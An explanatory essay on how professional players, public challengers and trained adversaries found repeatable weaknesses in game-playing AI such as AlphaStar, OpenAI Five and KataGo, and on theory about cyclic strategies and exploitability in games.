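AlphaStar first played a professional, Dario Wünsch (TLO), on 12 December 2018. TLO normally plays Zerg, but AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, so he prepared with about a hundred Protoss games. He told a commentator that he was "not pro level" with that race, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). AlphaStar won 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. MaNa was a much harder test. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

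Both men faced a different version of AlphaStar, called an agent, in every game. DeepMind had trained hundreds of agents against each other and picked five that complemented each other, which David Silver, who co-led the project, called "the least exploitable set of five agents" (Synced). As in poker, mixing strategies made AlphaStar harder to exploit, because a habit MaNa spotted in one game might be missing from the next.

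On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced the ten wins, and MaNa played one more game live against a new agent. He used a flying transport called a Warp Prism to drop Immortals, which are slow but powerful ground units, at the edge of AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar's army turned back to defend, MaNa lifted his units out before it arrived, then returned once it had set off again. AlphaStar sent its army back several times instead of leaving a few units at home or building something to shoot the transport down. Meanwhile, MaNa built a stronger army, then attacked and won.

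Accounts of the game differ. Synced says MaNa raided with Stalkers, a lighter unit. A viewer posting during the broadcast, in a discussion thread started by gwern, blamed the Warp Prism drops. gwern noticed a group of AlphaStar's units going past MaNa's army without doing anything. MaNa also kept an Observer, an invisible scout, in AlphaStar's base to see what it was building.

### Why MaNa won the rematch

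The agents that won in December could see every visible unit on the map at once. The January agent had to move a camera around, as humans do, and saw details only on the current screen. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), from the research group AI Impacts, suggests that these two handicaps mattered most. The agent seemed to have more trouble with events on opposite sides of the map and to split its army less readily, as one would expect if it struggled with its camera. Training time made a large difference too. The agents that had played TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later played MaNa.

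DeepMind thought the camera restriction made little difference because the camera agent was rated above 7,000 on the internal leaderboard, almost as high as an agent without the restriction. But that rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so it would not reflect this weakness if none of them used repeated drops. The rating gap between chess engines and humans is uncertain for a similar reason.

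MaNa may also have learned something general from his five losses. After the December match he said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions, habits that were less useful against AlphaStar because it did not panic or get tired. In January he instead found a mistake that it made every time.

The scores alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. After five straight wins, a loss rate as high as about 45% was still plausible at 95% confidence, so a single loss would not have been very surprising even if MaNa had played one of the December agents again. The way AlphaStar lost is more informative. Korzekwa points out that nobody wins professional tournaments by getting an opponent to repeat the same obvious error, and that later versions of AlphaStar, with more training, still made errors of this kind. The camera and the short training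 probably made the January agent easier to beat, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A rematch against the December agents would have been a better test, but it never took place.

### Training some agents only to find weaknesses

DeepMind's next version, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, could play all three races. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. The agents then improved by playing in what DeepMind called a league.

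In ordinary self-play, an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent while forgetting how to beat an earlier one. The league kept frozen copies of old agents so that the current ones had to keep beating them. It trained three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one per race, learned to beat everyone else. These were the ones that later played humans.
- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter could use a reckless strategy that would lose to most other opponents, as long as it exposed a weakness in a main agent.
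- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the league saved a copy of it. Its training then restarted from the original imitation network, which made the exploiter more likely to find a different weakness.

Main agents spent about half their games against old opponents, chosen so that difficult ones came up more often. The chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to

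f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that wins half its games comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth, because 0.5² is 25 times 0.1². An opponent that always loses doesn't come up at all. If the league had chosen old opponents evenly, a main agent could have lost to one rare trick and still had an excellent average.

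In a smaller experiment with one race on one map, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824 against a fixed set of test opponents. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. As training went on, the main agents also did better against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league.

This resembles the repeated rounds of attack and defence that researchers later tried in Go, except that attackers and defenders trained at the same time. It has the same limitation, because the main agents could only learn to resist attacks that the exploiters found. For example, if no exploiter hid an invisible scout in an opponent's base, the main agents could not learn to look for one.

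DeepMind also tightened the limits on what AlphaStar could see and do. The agents had to use a camera, although they could still select their own units anywhere on the map. They could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five-second period, and each camera move counted as one. TLO, who advised the team and is a co-author of the paper, considered the new conditions fair.

### Anonymous games on the public ladder

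From July 2019, AlphaStar played on the European ladder, the public system that matches StarCraft II players of similar strength. Its opponents had opted in to possibly playing against it, but it used anonymous accounts, and the system chose the opponents and maps. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

AlphaStar's three agents ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. All three reached Grandmaster, the top league, but they were not better than the best professionals. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes AlphaStar as having beaten "all but the very best humans".

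Vinyals and colleagues also give TLO's rating of about 6,334, which they used to check their calculations. In their model, a player's chance of winning is roughly Φ(D/568), where D is the player's rating lead and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical game between each agent and TLO.

| AlphaStar's race | Ladder rating | Predicted chance of beating TLO |
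|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

A rating based on thirty games is accurate only to within about 250 points either way, so the Protoss agent might have been somewhat better than TLO. Even so, AlphaStar was far from winning almost all its games against the best humans under these conditions. The 5–0 scores from December, which suggested a much larger lead, came when TLO was playing his weaker race and the agents had a full view of the map and looser speed limits.

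Anonymity made the ratings more reliable, because opponents played normally instead of experimenting on a famous program. It also left them little chance to adapt. A typical opponent played one game of about ten minutes and learned only afterwards, if at all, that the other player was a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They stopped an earlier round of testing because its anonymity was compromised after 50 games, and then spread the final games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

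Players tried to find it anyway. They could recognize AlphaStar in recordings because it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts good players use to select their units. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the top 2% of players, beat an opponent that behaved strangely near the end, for example by dropping workers into his base to fight. Only after watching the recording did Lowko realize that it was probably AlphaStar. He had won with ordinary good play rather than a strategy designed to beat it.

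### The losses and what they had in common

DeepMind published recordings of all the ladder games. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) examined the 90 that the final agents played and found several kinds of failure that a prepared opponent might have been able to cause on purpose.

Some opponents won with early attacks that differed slightly from the usual ones. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base, then gradually builds more of them closer in. AlphaStar had learned to send workers to destroy the cannons before they were finished. One opponent squeezed a cannon between two other buildings. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack all three, so the cannon survived and AlphaStar lost.

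AlphaStar also failed to learn some simple rules. Lurkers are Zerg units that attack while invisible, and players normally counter them by building a unit that can detect them. In one game AlphaStar could have built a detector, but its army kept advancing into the Lurkers and retreating for several minutes without one. In another, a Zerg opponent had covered the site of AlphaStar's next base with creep, a living substance on which Terran players cannot build. AlphaStar kept trying to build there for about five minutes.

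Walls caused similar trouble. When a Terran opponent blocked an entrance with buildings, AlphaStar's Zerglings ran back and forth in front of them. In another game, the opponent surrounded a cannon with workers. AlphaStar's soldiers could attack only at close range, so they had to kill a worker to reach the cannon, but AlphaStar kept ordering them to attack the cannon instead.

Several late games went wrong for AlphaStar after it had built a lead. One Terran opponent repeatedly killed its workers with Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. AlphaStar did not adjust, and its economy collapsed. In another game, the players attacked each other's bases at the same time. AlphaStar had a population of 135 to its opponent's 38, but the opponent destroyed buildings faster and protected its own remaining ones. AlphaStar's soldiers wandered the map without finding those buildings,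 and it lost.

Liu attributes these failures to a lack of reasoning and planning. Many human players at the same level also lose games in silly ways, and Liu picked these examples because they were striking. But a person who runs into invisible attackers usually tries something else after the first or second failure. AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed during play, so it would presumably repeat the mistake the next day.

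Its openings were also predictable. The Protoss agent opened every game with the same two kinds of raiding unit, whatever race it faced, and the Zerg agent followed one basic plan in 93% of its games. An opponent who knew this could have prepared a reply before the game started. An October post, also titled *AlphaStar*, quotes MaNa as saying he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses" in the final version (DeepMind, 2019). Nobody organised a match where he could try to exploit them.

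### Speed and strategy

After the December matches, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. TLO's figure is a poor comparison because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly when held down.

Average action rates don't show what matters in a fight. In his second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, compared with AlphaStar's 495. But Korzekwa found that MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching quickly between his workers and his main building without giving any new orders. AlphaStar's peak came in a decisive battle, where it moved units individually, attacked the weakest targets and used special abilities at the right moment.

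Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 recordings of games between professionals. The humans usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and none clearly exceeded 450, excluding pointless clicks and routine orders. AlphaStar reached almost 500 in every game it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. This was probably enough to affect the results substantially, because a player whose units survive longer can win with a worse plan or use plans that would be reckless for anyone else.

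The stricter limits in the ladder version reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. In the Protoss agent's games, AlphaStar averaged fewer total actions per minute than its opponents (200 to 247) but more effective actions (182 to 154) by the game's own count, which leaves out useless repeats. Liu estimates that after subtracting camera movements, which take up more of a human's actions, AlphaStar made about 58% more effective actions than its opponents. It also never clicked on the wrong unit by accident. In one game it fought off a group of Zerglings with its workers, pulling each injured worker out of a crowd of overlapping units, without losing any workers.

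However, speed and accuracy alone would not have taken AlphaStar to Grandmaster. The version that only imitated human games was rated about 3,700, above 84% of players, and league training raised the average rating to about 6,050. Some of that improvement must have come from more skilful control of units, but some probably came from better strategy, since TLO praised AlphaStar's judgement of when to fight or retreat. Vinyals and colleagues also found that letting an agent act faster than the normal limit made it slightly worse, possibly because it spent its training refining battles instead of learning varied strategies.

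The best test would be to slow AlphaStar down until its control was clearly worse than a professional's and see whether it still won. Liu suggests limiting effective actions and adding occasional errors. So far, AlphaStar's edge seems to come from excellent execution and sound, ordinary strategy, and it seems much less able to respond to unusual play.

### BlizzCon and later programs

In November 2019 DeepMind brought AlphaStar to BlizzCon, the convention run by the game's publisher, Blizzard. *Take That, Humans!* reports that visitors queued to play it and mostly lost. Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the best players in the world, also played it there. His games were informal, and DeepMind does not seem to have published them as a controlled test. They are therefore weak evidence of how AlphaStar compared with the best players, and weaker evidence of how it would perform against someone with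 time to study it.

Other teams built on DeepMind's methods. A program called SCC beat professionals in June 2020, but Liu notes that it averaged 250 to 400 actions per minute and infers from videos that it did not have to use a camera. Its wins are therefore more comparable to AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 than to its results on the ladder. TStarBot-X, also from 2020, is open source, so players can study it more freely, but it is weaker than SCC and relies partly on handwritten rules. As of late 2026, no program seems to have won a long series against top professionals under limits as strict as those on the ladder.

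The public could not study AlphaStar at length because DeepMind released recordings and an outline of the code, but not the trained networks. People could watch AlphaStar's mistakes but couldn't test whether they could cause them. MaNa's six games are the closest published example of a professional knowingly playing AlphaStar, studying it, and returning to play it again. He won the only game he played after a break.

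## Dota 2: OpenAI's bots in public play

OpenAI twice invited the public to try to beat its bots for the video game Dota 2, and in 2019 one team beat them ten times with the same plan. These players had a better chance to adapt than AlphaStar's ladder opponents, most of whom did not know they were playing a program.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet, including the towers that guard each side. Players earn gold, mostly by killing, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. A team sees only what is near its own units and buildings.

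### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first bot played a one-on-one version of Dota 2 that some tournaments also use. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. The bot learned by playing against itself. Between 7 and 11 August 2017, the newest version at the time of each match won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

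The bot lost only once, to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with a wand at that stage. Pajkatt lured it into attacking, healed himself and won. OpenAI then added the early wand to the purchases that bots could make in training. Three days later another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot was casting spells out of its opponent's sight. A wand gains healing power when an enemy casts a spell in view, so this kept the opponent's wand weak. OpenAI's staff had not known that rule. Sumail lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

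OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's annual world championship. Visitors played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means, and found three kinds of exploit.

Some players ran behind the bot's towers and got its new creeps to chase them. They repeated this until dozens of creeps were following them around the map, while the bot's tower slowly fell. A copy of the bot would have had little reason to leave the lane and run in circles, so self-play had probably never produced such a game.

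Others bought an orb of venom and a wind lace, which together made their hero much faster than the bot's at the start. They used this speed to get an early kill, then had to use that lead to get another. Bots in training chose from only a few dozen sets of items, so they had probably never faced this combination either.

The remaining exploit took more skill. It used razes, damaging blasts that are hard to aim. Players who landed three to five in quick succession killed the bot almost immediately. Several people rated 6,000 to 7,000 managed it, when 99.99% of players were rated below 7,500. It is less clear why self-play had not prepared the bot for this, since its copies could use the same blasts. Perhaps they rarely risked everything on them so early.

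OpenAI wrote that it could fix these problems much as it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. It moved on to the five-player game instead, and does not seem to have tested a repaired bot in public. It also expected that fixing exploits one at a time would not be enough in the full game, where strange situations are normal.

Self-play corrected one weakness without human help. Two days after Pajkatt's win, OpenAI found that its latest bot was giving up a lot of health at the start of each game to bait its opponent into attacking. The bait worked against other copies of the bot, so further training taught them to counter it. The visitors' tricks did not come up in self-play, so training did not teach the bot to resist them.

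### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. To prepare it for varied human play, OpenAI randomised the heroes, their starting strength and their items. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists its main matches, which the table summarises. Scores are from the bots' side.

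| Date | Human team | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | 2–1 | 18 heroes, a courier for each hero |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 18 heroes, a courier for each hero |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Line-ups set in advance, one courier per team |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | Line-ups set in advance, one courier per team |
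| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10–0 | Line-ups varied, one courier per team |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 17 heroes, one courier per team |

The full game had 117 heroes in 2019. OpenAI also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, because the bots could not handle them. Until autumn 2018, the bots did not support two other items, Bottle and Divine Rapier.

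Before a normal game, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five chose by estimating its chance of winning with each of about 11 million possible pairs of line-ups. In the first game on 5 August, it estimated a 95% chance of winning after the selection, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. For the third game, the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up for the bots. According to OpenAI (2018), the bots started with an estimated 2.9% chance and lost after 36 minutes. That estimate came from self-play, so the bots would probably have lost with that line-up even against copies of themselves. The loss therefore seems due more to the line-up than to a weakness in how they played.

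At The International later that month, someone outside OpenAI chose the line-ups, which removed any advantage the bots had in picking heroes. Each team also had only one courier, the unit that brings items from the shop to the heroes, and opponents could kill it. In earlier matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept delivering healing items so that the bots could attack almost without a break. The bots had trained under the new rule for only six days. They lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team, and to a group of Chinese stars, after holding a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the losses mainly to too little training, not to the new rule. The earlier match with Team Secret supports this view, because the bots lost two of the three games even with the old couriers and their own choice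 of heroes.

By April 2019 OpenAI Five had used eight times as much training compute as the August version, which it beat in 99.9% of games. That figure overstates the improvement, because the games used an update of Dota 2 that the older version had not trained on. The bots also did much better against humans, winning all 12 of their listed games from October on, including two against OG, the reigning world champions. If those games are treated as independent trials, the results rule out a loss rate above about 22%.

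The restrictions probably helped the bots against OG. The bots had trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years with a small pool of heroes, while OG's players were used to choosing from all of them. The bots' estimate of their chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG chose its first hero. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but after several weeks the bots played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of players (OpenAI, 2019). Berner and colleagues later found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but they tested only the early stages of training.

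The bots also had an advantage in fights. Dotabuff (2019), a site that publishes Dota statistics, credited most of their success against OG to correct split-second decisions about whom to attack, when to use spells and how long a hero could survive. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250. More importantly, it received all the available information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to see it.

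### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the bots online to find out whether people could exploit them. The event was called OpenAI Five Arena. The programmer Alex Irpan expected somebody to find an unorthodox strategy that the bots handled badly (Irpan, 2019).

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. The bots won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. The total includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Many quit because they were losing, and some left right after choosing heroes, before the fighting began. Others probably had technical problems or had to leave. Excluding all the abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

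The bots won their first 458 games. They first lost a little over six hours after the start, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. In all, 29 teams beat the bots at least once. Their players had an average rating of about 6,500, far above the typical player's.

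OpenAI turned off learning during the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports, so a plan that worked against OpenAI Five on Friday would still work on Sunday. Players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord. One team won ten games in a row. The other 28 teams that beat the bots had the remaining 32 wins between them, so at most four of those teams could have won more than once.

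### How one team won ten times

The team with ten wins used split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in separate lanes while avoiding large fights. Its players also killed the bots' creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. Under a rule called backdoor protection, buildings are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby, so the bots could not destroy the base quickly even when they got to it.

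The players also used invisibility to attack a building and escape before the bots could catch them. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because the bots were slow to return and defend it.

This plan avoided the fights the bots were best at. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles throughout its training, and that its early versions fell behind when the other team refused to fight. In self-play, both sides tended to join these battles, so the bots probably had little practice against a team that kept avoiding battle. During training, OpenAI had assigned heroes to particular lanes and penalised them for leaving, because all five tended to move down one lane together. A later test suggested that these measures had made little difference.

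The idea of spreading the bots out predated Arena. After the August 2018 losses, The Wire noted that the bots seemed reluctant to split up. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said after the April match that his team had needed to split them up (The Register (2019)). But OG had only two games to make this work, while an Arena team could keep trying for three days. MaNa's drops had exploited a similar weakness in AlphaStar, whose whole army kept turning back to deal with a small raid.

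Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody in the Arena had found the kind of easy exploit that works against handwritten bots. The results support this, since very few teams won more than once. But a difficult method can still be reliable for players who can carry it out. Split-pushing is also a normal strategy against humans, so the team's success may have come partly from playing it unusually well.

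### Why the average hides the method

The bots' 99.4% win rate is an average over thousands of teams, nearly all of which played ordinary Dota, so it does not mean that every team had a 0.6% chance of winning. Without their ten straight losses, the bots would have won 7,215 of 7,247 games, or 99.6%, so the streak lowered their average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Luck can't plausibly explain the ten-game streak. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games overall. A team with that chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. Even among 3,193 teams, such a streak would be very unlikely unless one of them had a much better chance of winning each game.

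The bots' overall win rate would have been much lower if the split-pushing method had spread. If one game in ten had been against a team that won 90% of the time by split-pushing, and the bots had won 99.6% of the rest, their overall win rate would have been about 91%. If every team had used the method equally well, it would have been 10%.

Nobody knows how many teams could have learned to do this. The Arena lasted just over three days, most of the players were amateurs, and OpenAI retired the bots from competition afterwards. A professional team with a copy of the bots and a month to practise might have won regularly. But the method may also have needed such good coordination that few teams would have mastered it.

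It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI could have fixed the weakness. In 2017 it dealt with the early wand within days, but that only required adding one item to a list of purchases. To practise against split-pushing, the bots would have needed training opponents that avoided group fights and attacked buildings. AlphaStar's league included exploiter agents trained to find such weaknesses, but OpenAI Five trained only against current and past versions of itself.

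Part of the system also could not improve through training, because handwritten rules controlled the courier and chose which items the heroes bought. Brockman called such scripting "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought the bots could still learn to handle invisibility. That may have been optimistic, because players usually need to buy items to reveal invisible heroes, and the bots could not choose their own purchases.

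OpenAI trained a new version from scratch after the Arena. In two months, using about a fifth of the original compute, the new version reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that OpenAI could make the bots much stronger, but not that it had fixed the weakness, because the old version did not play like the team that had beaten it. OpenAI does not seem to have tested the new version against human teams.

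### Honor of Kings and League of Legends

Tencent has run larger public tests in Honor of Kings, a Chinese game similar to Dota 2. In 2019 its one-on-one agents lost only 4 of 2,100 games against visitors to a games convention. In May 2020 Tencent let skilled players challenge its five-player agents, which could use 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five. The agents won about 97.7% of roughly 642,000 games. Humans still won nearly 15,000, and it is unclear from the average whether some teams had found a method they could repeat. The agents also won 40 of 42 games against professionals, but these were too few for the professionals to study the agents in depth.

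In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the world's best team at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2, to a match against Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, Musk said that Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at the screen, and would react and click no faster than a human. These conditions would remove much of the advantage that OpenAI Five had in fights. The reigning champions, South Korea's T1, replied that they were ready, but Sheep Esports noted that the two sides had not agreed on a date or the players. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* later described the match as scheduled for 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no report of it taking place.

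## Features that predict whether a machine's lead survives counter-strategy

Libratus kept its lead while four professionals studied it for 20 days, but KataGo's 2022 network lost to a strong amateur who had studied another program's wins against it. If some feature of the programs or the matches explained this difference, people could use it to forecast the next case. On the cases so far, none of the promising features predicts the outcome much better than guessing.

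### Transitive skill and cyclic strategy

Elo ratings assume that skill is transitive, with all players in one consistent order, but strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any symmetric two-player zero-sum game split into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

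result(A, B) = [f(A) − f(B)] + c(A, B)

Here f is a rating, and the difference between two ratings is the transitive part. The cyclic part, c, is what the ratings don't explain. It averages zero for each player, so anyone who does better than predicted against some opponents must do worse than predicted against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that only one such split exists if every opponent counts equally. In that case, each player's rating is their average result.

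Suppose A beats B 75–25, B beats C 75–25, and C beats A 60–40. Each cell below gives the row player's wins minus losses in 100 games, followed by the transitive and cyclic parts of that difference.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 = 10 + 40 | −20 = 20 − 40 | 10 |
| B | −50 = −10 − 40 | 0 | 50 = 10 + 40 | 0 |
| C | 20 = −20 + 40 | −50 = −10 − 40 | 0 | −10 |

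A has the best rating and C the worst, so the ratings predict that A will beat C by 20. The cyclic part favors C by twice that much, so C wins.

A cyclic part doesn't always produce an upset. If A beat C 70–30 instead, the three players would have a consistent order, but the ratings would predict that A beats C by 60 instead of 40. *On the Limitations of Elo* argues that real games are mostly like this.

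KataGo's results can look almost entirely cyclic or almost entirely transitive, depending on which players are in the pool. Suppose KataGo wins every game against an amateur, the amateur wins every game against the ring adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97–3, roughly as it did at 4,096 visits. With these three players, the ratings are 2 for KataGo, 0 for the amateur and −2 for the adversary. With 98 such amateurs instead of one, KataGo's rating rises to 97 and the adversary's falls to −97, although the adversary still wins 97% of its games against KataGo.

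Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues warn that a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better. People comparing KataGo with amateurs before 2022 were in a similar position, because they had not yet seen a strategy that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

Cycles, where strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, can also make self-play return to earlier strategies without improving overall. Learning to beat its latest version makes a program better against all opponents only if skill is transitive.

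### Do cycles fade near the top?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter less as play gets better. The paper describes a game's strategies as forming a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cyclic play at that level. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The top widens at middling skill, where many styles beat each other in cycles. It narrows again among the best players, who can handle most styles, so skill decides the result.

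The mathematical proof in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" covers only the wide middle of the top, which represents strategies of intermediate skill. It shows, for example, that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the construction, each player uses stones on one half of the board to spell out an identification number. Each then reads the other's number and plays to win or to lose according to a table fixed in advance, which can contain any cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, and the proof implies nothing about strong play.

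The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues, who generated about 1,000 simple programs for each of several small games by varying the programs' search depth and random tie-breaking. Some of the programs tried to lose. The researchers computed an equilibrium mixture of the programs, set aside the programs in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. A layer with many programs is a level at which no single style wins. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small versions of Hex, Quoridor and Go, the widest layers were in the middle.

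*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) found that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common at middling skill and rarer among the strongest players. The largest Go board it tested was 4×4, and the ring attack doesn't work on boards smaller than 11×11, so this experiment could not have found the attack. The paper also found the pattern among 900 agents from AlphaStar's league, but cautioned that it might reflect how DeepMind had trained the agents and not StarCraft II itself. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but those games were between ordinary users, who rarely train to beat one particular opponent. The paper also gives an example of a cycle among saved versions of a self-play xiangqi program.

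Wang and colleagues treat their Go adversary as evidence against the spinning-top claim, because it plays like a novice yet beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The claim can still hold, but only if KataGo is placed lower. Sorting a perfect player, KataGo, an amateur and the adversary into layers by the same method puts the perfect player alone in the top layer. The other three share the next one, because KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. On this reading, KataGo was never near the top of Go, only far above humans in ordinary play. The claim then loses most of its practical value, because a huge lead over humans no longer shows that a program has left the region where such cycles occur.

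Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among several battlefields, the layers kept getting wider towards the top. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so the best players have to mix many of them unpredictably. Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards, looked similar.

### Searching for best responses

Researchers can look for a program's weaknesses by training an opponent to beat it. Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). Wang and colleagues note that those robots performed below human level, and that an adversary could often win by causing small changes in their actions. It remained unclear whether a very strong program would be as vulnerable.

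*Approximate exploitability* tested the idea on stronger programs. Once one player's strategy is fixed, searching for the best reply is an ordinary learning problem that a program can take on. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to calculate the best reply exactly, the replies this method found won between 86% and nearly 100% of what a perfect opponent could win.

The researchers then attacked their own copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go and chess. In Go, the attacker learned to win no matter how much the program searched, though the attacker took longer to learn when the program searched more. The wins depended on leaving dead stones on the board when the game was scored, as with the passing trick against KataGo.

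The chess attack worked against a version of the program saved early in training but failed against later ones. This is weak evidence that chess programs are safer, because the attacker started with random weights and never won a game against the later versions, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by first training their attacker against weak versions of KataGo. The chess program was also much weaker than a top engine, and could not beat Stockfish above level 5.

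The same paper points out that exploitability is a crude measure for games like chess. A strong program that loses to one brilliant line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The paper suggests also measuring how much training the attack needs. By that standard, KataGo's ring weakness was much harder to find than its passing weakness, which took about a hundredth as much compute.

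More recent work has focused on making programs harder to exploit. *ApproxED* (2023) trains a program alongside the strategies that do best against it, and adjusts the program to reduce their winnings. It did better than earlier methods, but on games far smaller than Go, such as versions of rock-paper-scissors. Straka and colleagues also cite a large 2026 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, in which carefully tuned ordinary learning methods produced strategies about as hard to exploit as those from specialised methods, or harder. Nobody seems to have published a trained attack on the strongest new programs of 2025 and 2026.

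### How each feature could protect a lead

Closeness to equilibrium is the only feature on the list backed by a proof, and that proof applies only to two-player zero-sum games where the strategy was computed for the full game.

Search during play lets a program catch a mistake its network would make, if the refutation is close enough to find. In games with hidden information, search can also weaken play. Sokota and colleagues found that search raised the rating of their Stratego program, Ataraxos, from 2,095 to 2,218. When they removed the penalty that kept the searched moves close to the network's choices, the rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the network alone. The search was exploiting quirks of Ataraxos's network that other opponents did not share.

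Varied training opponents give a program practice against more styles. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a training pool with a strategy that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through strategies without making progress. Above a certain size, the pool nearly always reached the best strategies, but in some games, such as purely cyclic ones, no size was enough. They suspected that cycles cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, and cited the exploits humans found in OpenAI Five as an example.

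Opponents find weaknesses more easily when they have a copy of the program or can play it repeatedly, and updates to the program limit how long a discovery stays useful. How much opponents learn from each game also varies widely. MaNa could see within a single game that his drops worked against AlphaStar, while Libratus's opponents needed thousands of hands to tell a real weakness from luck.

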